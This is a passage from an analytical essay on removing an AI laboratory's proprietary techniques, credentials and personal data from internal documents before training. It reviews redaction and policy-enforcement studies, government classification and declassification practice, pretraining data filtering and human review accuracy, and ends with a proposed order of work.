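A laboratory could write its policy in ordinary language and have a model apply it, instead of building a formula. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Mphasis, an information-technology company. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write synthetic documents, redaction rules and correctly redacted versions with explanations, then fine-tuned Phi 3.5, a small model, on these examples. A user gives the system a rule and a document, and it splits the document into chunks. For each chunk, it returns the sensitive spans, a redacted version and the reason for each redaction.

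One of the five subject areas in the training data is proprietary methodologies and intellectual property, which makes this one of the few systems designed to redact techniques. On a hand-redacted validation set, the model removed over 95% of the sensitive material. Claude, acting as an attacker, recovered less than 10% of the removed words.

Those scores are weak evidence of performance on a research log. Arunagiri and colleagues call precision high but give no figure for it, and they don't report the size of the validation set or a separate score for proprietary methods. Their example documents are business papers such as client proposals, where a company tends to introduce its method as its own. None of the eight snippets presents a method that way. Splitting documents into chunks adds another difficulty, because the sentence that explains why a setting matters may be in a different chunk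 or file from the setting itself.

The attack score can understate leaks too. It counts only words that the model removed, so a technique that the model overlooked doesn't affect it. It also requires an exact match, so a guess of 20% where the original had 19% counts as a failure, even though it would be almost as useful to a rival.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested policies on a larger scale in *DynaGuard*, although their system judges whole chatbot conversations and doesn't mark spans. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies with simulated conversations that obey or break them. The test set has 543 conversations that people designed separately, with rules that don't occur in the training data. The eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard model had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini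 and 13.1% for LlamaGuard3, which was made to enforce a fixed set of safety categories. All of these models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

DynaGuard made almost no mistakes on industry-specific policies and none in the long-text category, but it was wrong on 73.4% of the cases that required factual knowledge and 60.7% of those with rules containing several clauses. A policy on techniques would involve both difficulties. For example, "Remove any training method that we haven't published, that nobody else has published, and that would help a competitor" has three conditions, and checking them takes up-to-date knowledge of the field. A larger model with access to a library of papers would probably do much better on the factual part.

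One of the worked examples that Hoover and colleagues gave their labelling model concerns trade secrets. A user tells a chatbot about a secret pasta sauce and starts listing the ingredients: olive oil, an onion, garlic, crushed tomatoes. The rule forbids the chatbot from spreading trade secrets. The sample answer treats the recipe as a trade secret because the user wants to keep it secret, and discusses only whether the chatbot spread it. It rates the case 6 out of 10 for ambiguity. It doesn't address whether other cooks already know the recipe, and the equivalent question is the hard part of classifying a research technique. Hoover and colleagues also filtered out ambiguous policies while building the dataset, so DynaGuard's scores come from cases that are clearer than many research notes would be.

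Neither development team tested its system on ordinary research notes or measured the share of techniques it found there. Arunagiri and colleagues made their own validation set because they knew of no suitable open benchmark for their kind of redaction. To measure recall for techniques, a laboratory would likewise have to label a sample of its own files. Old files, such as those from two years ago, could be easier to label because staff can see which details the laboratory later published as discoveries or rivals adopted.

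### Whether models can judge the worth of an idea

The question about rivals requires judging how valuable a research idea is, and researchers have begun to measure how well models do this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. The benchmark has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores.

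Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model was within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points.

Some errors came from how the test presented the proposals. Swapping the order of the proposals in a pair changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which would imply that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those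 18 pairs, models improved by 17 points. A model judging a research note might similarly overrate a detail because the note's author sounds excited about it.

Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% after pairs of researchers talked through their differences and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly confident judgements. Some of the early disagreement came from simple misreading. If a laboratory asked individual employees to label techniques for scrubbing, the labels might be too inconsistent to train or test a detector. Discussion would help, but the researchers in the study spent an hour discussing each group of five prompts, with three proposals per prompt, and no laboratory could do that for a million documents.

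TASTE is only indirect evidence about techniques. Its proposals describe work that nobody has done yet, so a judge has to predict whether it would succeed. The note about run 14 includes the outcome (the change fixed the spike), which removes much of the guesswork. On the other hand, TASTE includes only pairs with a clear winner, whereas a scrubber would have to decide about every borderline remark.

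Models may do better on other forms of research judgement. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict which papers attract more citations also worked on papers from later years and from fields it hadn't seen. But citations show what researchers valued after publication, and an unpublished trick for stabilising a training run has none. A model trained this way might also prefer broad, quotable ideas to small settings that save money.

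A scrubber also has to judge whether rivals would soon find a technique themselves, which requires some ability to predict where a field is going. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models identified the tasks and general methods that a field was pursuing but rarely its concrete approaches. A 19% code share and a hardest-last order are concrete approaches of this kind, so a model's failure to think of such a technique is weak evidence that other laboratories won't think of it either.

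A laboratory might get better answers by asking a model narrow questions. "Is this valuable?" resembles the TASTE task, on which models do badly. "Would this change make a training run of this size more stable or cheaper?" gives the model a fixed goal, and "Does any of these papers describe it?" gives it documents to check. Hoover and colleagues similarly had a model check one rule at a time when labelling their conversations, because they considered general models best at that. A laboratory would still need to test the approach on labelled research notes before relying on it.

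### Fragments in many documents

Even a perfect judge of single documents could leave a technique in the corpus, because harmless fragments can add up to one. Suppose the scrubber has removed the line about document order from the configuration file. The following texts, also invented, remain elsewhere:

| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| Ticket | "The scoring job has to finish before Atlas starts." |
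| Code comment | "score = the small model's loss on this document" |
| Chat | "Atlas reads in score order now, low to high." |
| Run log | "Atlas: no spikes since the restart." |

A rival could not work out what to do from any one of these texts, but someone who reads all four learns that the laboratory measures how hard each document is for a small model, trains the large model on the easiest documents first, and has had no instability since. This is the technique the scrubber removed, in more detail than the configuration file contained. A person who can search the texts could assemble it in a few minutes. A model trained on all four might also connect them, since three mention Atlas and the fourth defines the score.

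The C-sanitized definition covers groups of terms, but only within one document, and Sánchez and Batet suggest dividing long documents into paragraphs or sentences to save time. Extending the check to a whole corpus by brute force isn't feasible, because a million documents form about 500 billion pairs and more than 10¹⁷ groups of three. A program has to narrow the search by following links such as shared project names, authors, dates and run numbers. The list of project names is therefore useful after all, because replacing "Atlas" with a different label in each document would make the fragments harder to connect, with the same trade-off as pseudonyms for people.

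The more often documents repeat the parts of a method, the more of it is likely to survive scrubbing. Suppose a recipe has four essential parts, each mentioned in three documents, and the scrubber has an independent 50% chance of finding each mention. A part survives unless the scrubber finds all three mentions, so its chance of surviving is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The chance that the whole recipe stays in the corpus is 0.875⁴, or about 59%. If the scrubber had a 90% chance of finding each mention, that would fall to about 0.5%.

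A rival needs every essential part of the technique, so the laboratory can also concentrate on removing one. If staff search by hand for the three mentions of how the score works and have a 95% chance of finding each, at least one mention survives 14% of the time, which is much better than 59%, even if the scrubber misses everything else. The missing part has to be hard to guess, though. A rival who knows that a laboratory sorts its documents by difficulty could try several ways of measuring difficulty and might find one that works just as well.

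A laboratory can check the result by giving a model every remaining document about Atlas and asking it to write down the training recipe. If the model succeeds, staff can see which fragments it used and remove more of them. But staff can recognise success only if they already know the recipe, so the check can't show that the corpus is free of techniques that nobody at the laboratory has identified as valuable.

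## Labels, exclusion of whole documents and human review

Finding techniques in finished text is hard partly because the searcher usually knows less than the author. When Raman wrote the note about run 14, she probably knew whether the 19% code share was a new discovery or common practice. An organisation can therefore ask authors to label what they write. It can also leave out whole projects, which avoids judging each sentence, or pay people to read the documents. Governments have long labelled and reviewed their secret papers, and auditors and researchers have measured how often labellers and reviewers make mistakes.

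### Classification guides and paragraph marks

In the US government, a small number of officials decide which information would damage national security if it got out. Other staff apply those decisions using classification guides. *Classified National Security Information* (eCFR, 2010) requires a guide to "state precisely the elements of information to be protected". The guide must also give a level of secrecy for each element, a reason for the protection, and a date or event that ends it, and must name the responsible official and a contact for questions.

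A guide for the imaginary laboratory might include these entries:

| Element | Who may see it | Reason | Protect until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code in the Atlas data mixture | Training team | Prevents an instability that rivals may still have | Someone publishes it |
| Order of documents in Atlas | Training team | Makes large runs more stable | Someone publishes it |
| Scores on public benchmarks | All staff | Would reveal launch plans | The model's release |
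| Use of LoRA | Anyone | Already published | – |

With this guide, an author or a program only has to recognise that the sentence gives the code share for Atlas, which is much easier than judging from the note whether 19% is valuable.

Under eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, authors then mark the start of each portion of a classified document, ordinarily a paragraph, with a symbol such as (S) for secret or (U) for unclassified. The whole document takes the highest level of any portion. If someone reuses a marked passage, the mark goes with it. Software that prepares a training corpus could therefore drop the secret paragraphs and keep the rest.

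The same rules cover email, web pages and databases. An email reply must carry a marking that covers the entire string of messages below it. A link's marking depends on what its address reveals, not on what the linked page contains. If nobody can determine the level of a database query's results, the results get the highest level in the database. This default is safe, but it would remove a lot of harmless text from a training corpus.

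The regulations also cover unclassified pieces of information that together reveal something new that may need protection. Staff must refer these cases to an official who can classify the information, but someone must first notice the connection.

A guide can list only what somebody has already recognised as sensitive, so Raman's fix wouldn't have been in it on the day she found it. Federal agencies must review their guides at least once every five years, which would be far too slow for a laboratory whose methods change every few months.

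### How accurately people mark documents

Auditors regularly find documents with missing or incorrect markings. For *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 111 classified documents from five Defense Department offices. It questioned the classification decision for 26% of them and found at least one marking error in 83%.

*DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026) covers documents that are sensitive but unclassified. Their first page must have a block stating the type of information, the office it came from and any limits on distribution. The department's units reported that the block was missing from 9% of documents from 2023 and 11% from 2024. When the inspector general's staff audited 300 documents in 2023, it was missing from 48%. The staff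 hadn't chosen those documents at random, so 48% isn't an estimate for the whole department, but the gap between the units' figures and the audit's is a good reason to have outsiders check the labels.

The inspectors also examined 40 types of document from one operation. Of these, 28 had no block or used an outdated marking. The other 12 all restricted distribution, and eight limited it to federal employees or to employees and contractors, which would exclude Congress. The inspectors suspected that staff chose these restrictions by default because their training was unclear.

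The same organisation can therefore leave some sensitive documents unlabelled and label others needlessly. A missing label could let a sensitive technique into the training data, while a needless one would remove useful text. A laboratory shouldn't treat unlabelled documents as cleared for training, especially since everything written before it introduced labels will be unlabelled.

These audits reveal more about errors in paperwork than errors in judgement, since a document can lack a required line even though its author judged the content correctly. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* makes this criticism of an earlier Pentagon review, which found discrepancies in 70% of the documents and errors in every email it examined. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG, 2013) found no sign of widespread misclassification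 in its sample, although officials persistently misunderstood parts of the process.

The result for email should still concern laboratories, because much of an internal corpus is messages. Researchers are unlikely to put a symbol before every line of chat. It's more realistic to label a channel, folder or project once and ask authors to mark only the exceptions.

### Leaving out whole projects or periods

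Excluding whole projects requires fewer decisions than reviewing documents individually, with each decision covering many documents. Suppose a laboratory has a million documents from 500 projects, and the project leaders say that 25 projects involve unpublished techniques. If those 25 contain 60,000 documents, the laboratory can remove them after 500 decisions and lose only 6% of the corpus.

Excluding 6% of a million documents removes more than 6% of their value for training, because the excluded documents probably describe the laboratory's best recent work. It also misses references to excluded projects in other documents, such as a ticket about when Atlas starts. If 2% of the remaining documents contain such references, a person or a program still has to check 18,800 documents. That is a lot of work, but much less than checking all one million.

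A laboratory can also exclude documents from a recent period, such as the last 18 months, because many older techniques no longer need protection. RAND cited an estimate that 18 months of average progress reduces the computing power needed for a given result by almost 80%. However, a model trained only on older documents would learn some outdated practices, and a few old secrets may still be valuable.

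### Filtering out a hazardous subject

The best evidence on excluding documents comes from research on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to make models that anyone could download and modify. A little fine-tuning can undo safeguards added after pre-training, so the researchers tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models from the start. They targeted the topics covered by a public benchmark, such as virology and genetic engineering, as a safer substitute for real weapons knowledge.

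The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and removes those above a threshold. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

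In tests, the term list caught 98% of the target documents, but its precision was 44% to 58%. Used alone, it removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%, which suggests that most of what the list removed was harmless. The researchers mainly used stricter settings because they would rather remove too much than miss something.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. The final part of training used a smaller set with more specialised text, which they could filter differently:

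| Filter in main training | Filter in final part | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, each answer scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the filtered models couldn't compare the answers to the hazard questions, they scored close to the level of guessing, about 25%. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subjects, over ten times more than earlier safeguards did.

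The filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt. So if an internal assistant can search company files and open the Atlas notes, it can tell a user about the 19% code share even if the laboratory excluded those notes from training.

A subject like virology is much easier to filter than techniques scattered through routine notes. Virology has its own vocabulary, with terms such as "filoviruses" that rarely occur elsewhere. Raman's note uses the same words as hundreds of other notes about training runs, so a list of terms taken from it would flag most of the laboratory's logs. O'Brien and colleagues also had thousands of papers that experts had already sorted, whereas a laboratory would have to label its own examples. The laboratory would also have to judge whether rivals already know a technique, because only unknown techniques need protection, while a virology filter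 can ignore whether a paper's findings are new.

Removing too much is also a bigger problem for a laboratory than for the researchers, who could discard 8% of a huge web collection and replace it with other text. A laboratory has only one set of experiment logs, and it most wants the model to learn from the notes that contain techniques.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. By that reasoning, removing the few notes that mention the 19% code share should work if someone can find them all. A broader habit, such as adding code whenever training becomes unstable, would be harder to remove because it might show up in many runs. The study didn't test either case.

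### How well people find sensitive documents

Government archives rely on sensitivity review, in which people read documents before release to decide what to withhold. *Archives and AI* (2021) describes an argument that a document's subject alone can't determine whether it is sensitive, because sensitivity also depends on how people produced and used the document. A human reader should be better than a list of terms at taking this context into account.

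*How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) describes an experiment on how well people identify sensitive documents and whether software helps them. The eight participants had a background in politics or international relations and knew the UK's freedom of information law. After an hour of training, they searched real government documents for personal information and anything that could harm international relations. Each person read three batches of 20 documents, and an expert had judged five documents in each batch to be sensitive.

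For one batch, the participants had no help. For another, they saw predictions from a simulated classifier that was right about three of the five sensitive documents and 12 of the 15 harmless ones. For the remaining batch, every prediction matched the expert's judgement.

| Predictions shown | Sensitive documents found | Harmless documents cleared | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 68.3% | 151 |
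| Imperfect | 57.5% | 80.0% | 260 |
| Perfect | 85.0% | 77.5% | 244 |

Without help, the participants did no better than chance. They flagged about 32% of the sensitive documents and about 32% of the harmless ones. One person found none of the five sensitive documents.

The predictions made people faster and more accurate, but people using the imperfect classifier found about the same share of sensitive documents as the classifier itself did (57.5% against 60%). A laboratory therefore can't assume that a person who checks every document will catch what the software missed. Every participant also overruled at least one correct prediction from the perfect classifier.

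The study had only 40 judgements of sensitive documents in each condition, and professional reviewers would probably do better. But professionals also disagree with each other. McDonald and colleagues cite earlier work in which kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.55 for pairs of expert reviewers on 150 documents and 0.44 for groups of four on 50. A single expert had judged each document in the 2020 study, so some of the participants' apparent errors may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

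Reading every document also takes a long time. At 151 words per minute, a million 500-word documents would take about 55,000 hours, or roughly a year of work for 30 people. At 260 words per minute, they would still take about 32,000 hours.

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a company's files for documents the other side requested. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, analysed a review of documents from opioid litigation. An expert judged 73 documents in a random sample of 1,000 relevant. The first-pass reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert judged relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers had judged relevant. The overlap between their selections, calculated as the documents both judged relevant divided by the documents either did, was 0.32.

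In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, professional reviewers' judgments had an overlap of 0.16 to 0.35. One expert's judgments of the same documents at different times had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.81. These results concern relevance to a lawsuit rather than sensitivity, but they suggest that a laboratory should have two people label the same sample of notes before training a detector on anyone's labels.

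The laboratory may not need many labels. Cormack and Grossman trained an ordinary classifier on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' decisions. Its overlap with the expert was 0.36, slightly higher than the reviewers' own, perhaps because it learned their general pattern without copying all their individual mistakes.

### The State Department's cables

The US State Department uses software to make most of its decisions about declassifying old diplomatic cables, the formal reports that embassies send home. The government automatically declassifies historical records after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. The department trained a model on people's decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997, then used it in 2023 to review cables from 1998.

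*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's model, which gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. The model recommends releasing cables that score below 0.10 and withholding those that score above 0.90, and people decide the rest. At first the model made a confident decision on 61% of the cables. After reviewers checked a sample of these and the team retrained the model, the share rose to about 92%.

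In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of the 2,037 release decisions they examined but with only 58.1% of 405 decisions to withhold. The team traced the low figure to reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance. Reviewers ended up looking at every cable the model marked for withholding, every uncertain one and a random sample of the releases, about 20% of the total.

By June 2024 the system had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). It cost about $400,000 to develop, Federal News Network reported.

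An official quoted in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning to revolutionize records* said that the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time in a pilot on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. The department declassified 98% of the 1998 cables, so a program that released everything would have had a similar match rate on that year's cables.

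The disagreement rate for releases is more informative. Suppose the department withholds 2,000 of 100,000 cables and releases 80,000 on the model's decision alone. If reviewers would disagree with 0.5% of those releases, 400 of them are cables that a person would have withheld, or about one in six of all the cables that people consider sensitive. The true figure could be lower, because reviewers were misreading the guidance at the time and may have wanted to withhold too much.

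Cables are also easier to review than research notes. They have a uniform structure and useful details about their origin, they are 25 years old, and the department had years of past decisions to learn from. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) studied nearly a million cables from the 1970s, and their classifiers used the sender, recipient and subject keywords as well as the text. A laboratory can do the same if it keeps each note's author, channel, project and date until the review is over.

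Government agencies usually want to process sensitive documents on their own computers, which rules out many of the best commercial models, as *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) points out. An AI laboratory, by contrast, can run its own strongest model without sending the documents to anyone else.

### Contractors' files and failed companies' archives

The people who decide what is confidential may know much less about documents that a company obtained from elsewhere. For example, OpenAI worked with Handshake AI, a company that supplies training data, to collect contractors' past work. They asked for the actual files, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories, not summaries. WIRED revealed the project in January 2026 after reviewing internal documents (Abdullahi, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work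 to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that contractors also had to supply the original request for the work, and that OpenAI gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help remove private and proprietary material.

The contractor decides what to remove from each file. They know what the file was for and may remember which parts the team kept secret, but they may not know what the employer has since published, what it promised its customers or whether a particular figure would help a rival. The employer could answer those questions but isn't part of the process as reported. Lawyers cited by Storyboard18 saw a significant intellectual property risk in relying on contractors to identify confidential data. The scrubbing tool can't remove that risk, because it doesn't have access to the employer's knowledge either.

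In April 2026 SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, launched Asset Hub, where a closing company can license its whole archive of source code, documents, emails and Slack messages to AI developers, according to Gizmodo. SimpleClosure removes personal identifiers before a sale. TechSpot reports that such archives help developers build simulated workplaces for AI agents, and that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on these simulations.

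The founders decide whether to sell, and SimpleClosure decides what counts as personal and should be removed. It can find names and phone numbers, but as an outsider it may not recognise a nickname or know that only one person on the team spoke Finnish. The employees who wrote the messages would recognise these clues, but most will have left.

Removing only personal identifiers leaves the company's techniques in the archive. That may suit the seller, since a failed company has no competitive position to protect and the techniques are part of what the buyer is paying for. But the archive may also contain secrets that belong to customers or partners who are still in business. A founder might remember which agreements covered those secrets, but software that looks for personal identifiers isn't designed to detect them.

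Buyers also have a reason to prefer lightly edited files. In beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, which reproduces part of a Forbes report, the head of a company that sells simulated workplaces says developers need the "noise" of real environments to test models accurately. Heavy scrubbing would remove some of that noise, so neither buyer nor seller has much incentive to remove more than the law or their contract requires.

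### An order of work for one corpus

A laboratory that scrubs its own files can ask the people who wrote them, which gives it a large advantage over OpenAI's contractors or SimpleClosure. The following order makes use of that advantage:

1. Decide who will use the model, then choose the sources. A detail that is harmless in a model for the training team may be a leak in a company-wide assistant. Leave out personnel, legal and medical files at this point, before anyone copies them into a new store that could itself leak.
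2. Ask project leaders to write a short guide to their sensitive techniques, and exclude the projects or periods where these are too numerous to remove one by one. This has to come before any detection, because neither a reviewer nor a program can apply a rule that nobody has written.
3. Copy the remaining files to a restricted store, with their authors, dates, channels and labels, and group the duplicates. One decision can then apply to every copy, and later steps can use the details about each file's origin.
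4. Scan for credentials, remove them and revoke any that might still work. Do this before people or other programs read the files, since each new reader is another chance for a working password to escape. Scan whole files, because splitting them can separate the two halves of a key.
5. Look for techniques with a model that applies the written guide and checks the public literature. Send the uncertain passages to people who know the project, along with a random sample of those the model cleared. If people and the model disagree often, check whether the guide is unclear before retraining the model. Project names and authors should still be in the text at this stage, because they help connect fragments of the same technique.
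6. Replace personal identifiers. Doing this after the search for techniques means that a few reviewers will see colleagues' names and private remarks, so the laboratory should keep that group small. If the files contain a lot of personal material, it can put consistent pseudonyms in earlier and change them here.
7. Search the whole corpus again for every credential, name and technique that the earlier steps removed. The list of things to search for is complete only now, and a string that a detector missed in one file may be easy to find once it has turned up in another.
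8. Have people who didn't do the earlier reviews read a random sample of the finished text, with extra documents from risky sources such as agent transcripts. The sample has to come last because any earlier step can introduce mistakes, such as a replacement that damages a number. If the readers find a leak, fix the step that missed it, run the later steps again and draw a new sample, since the old one no longer represents the corpus.
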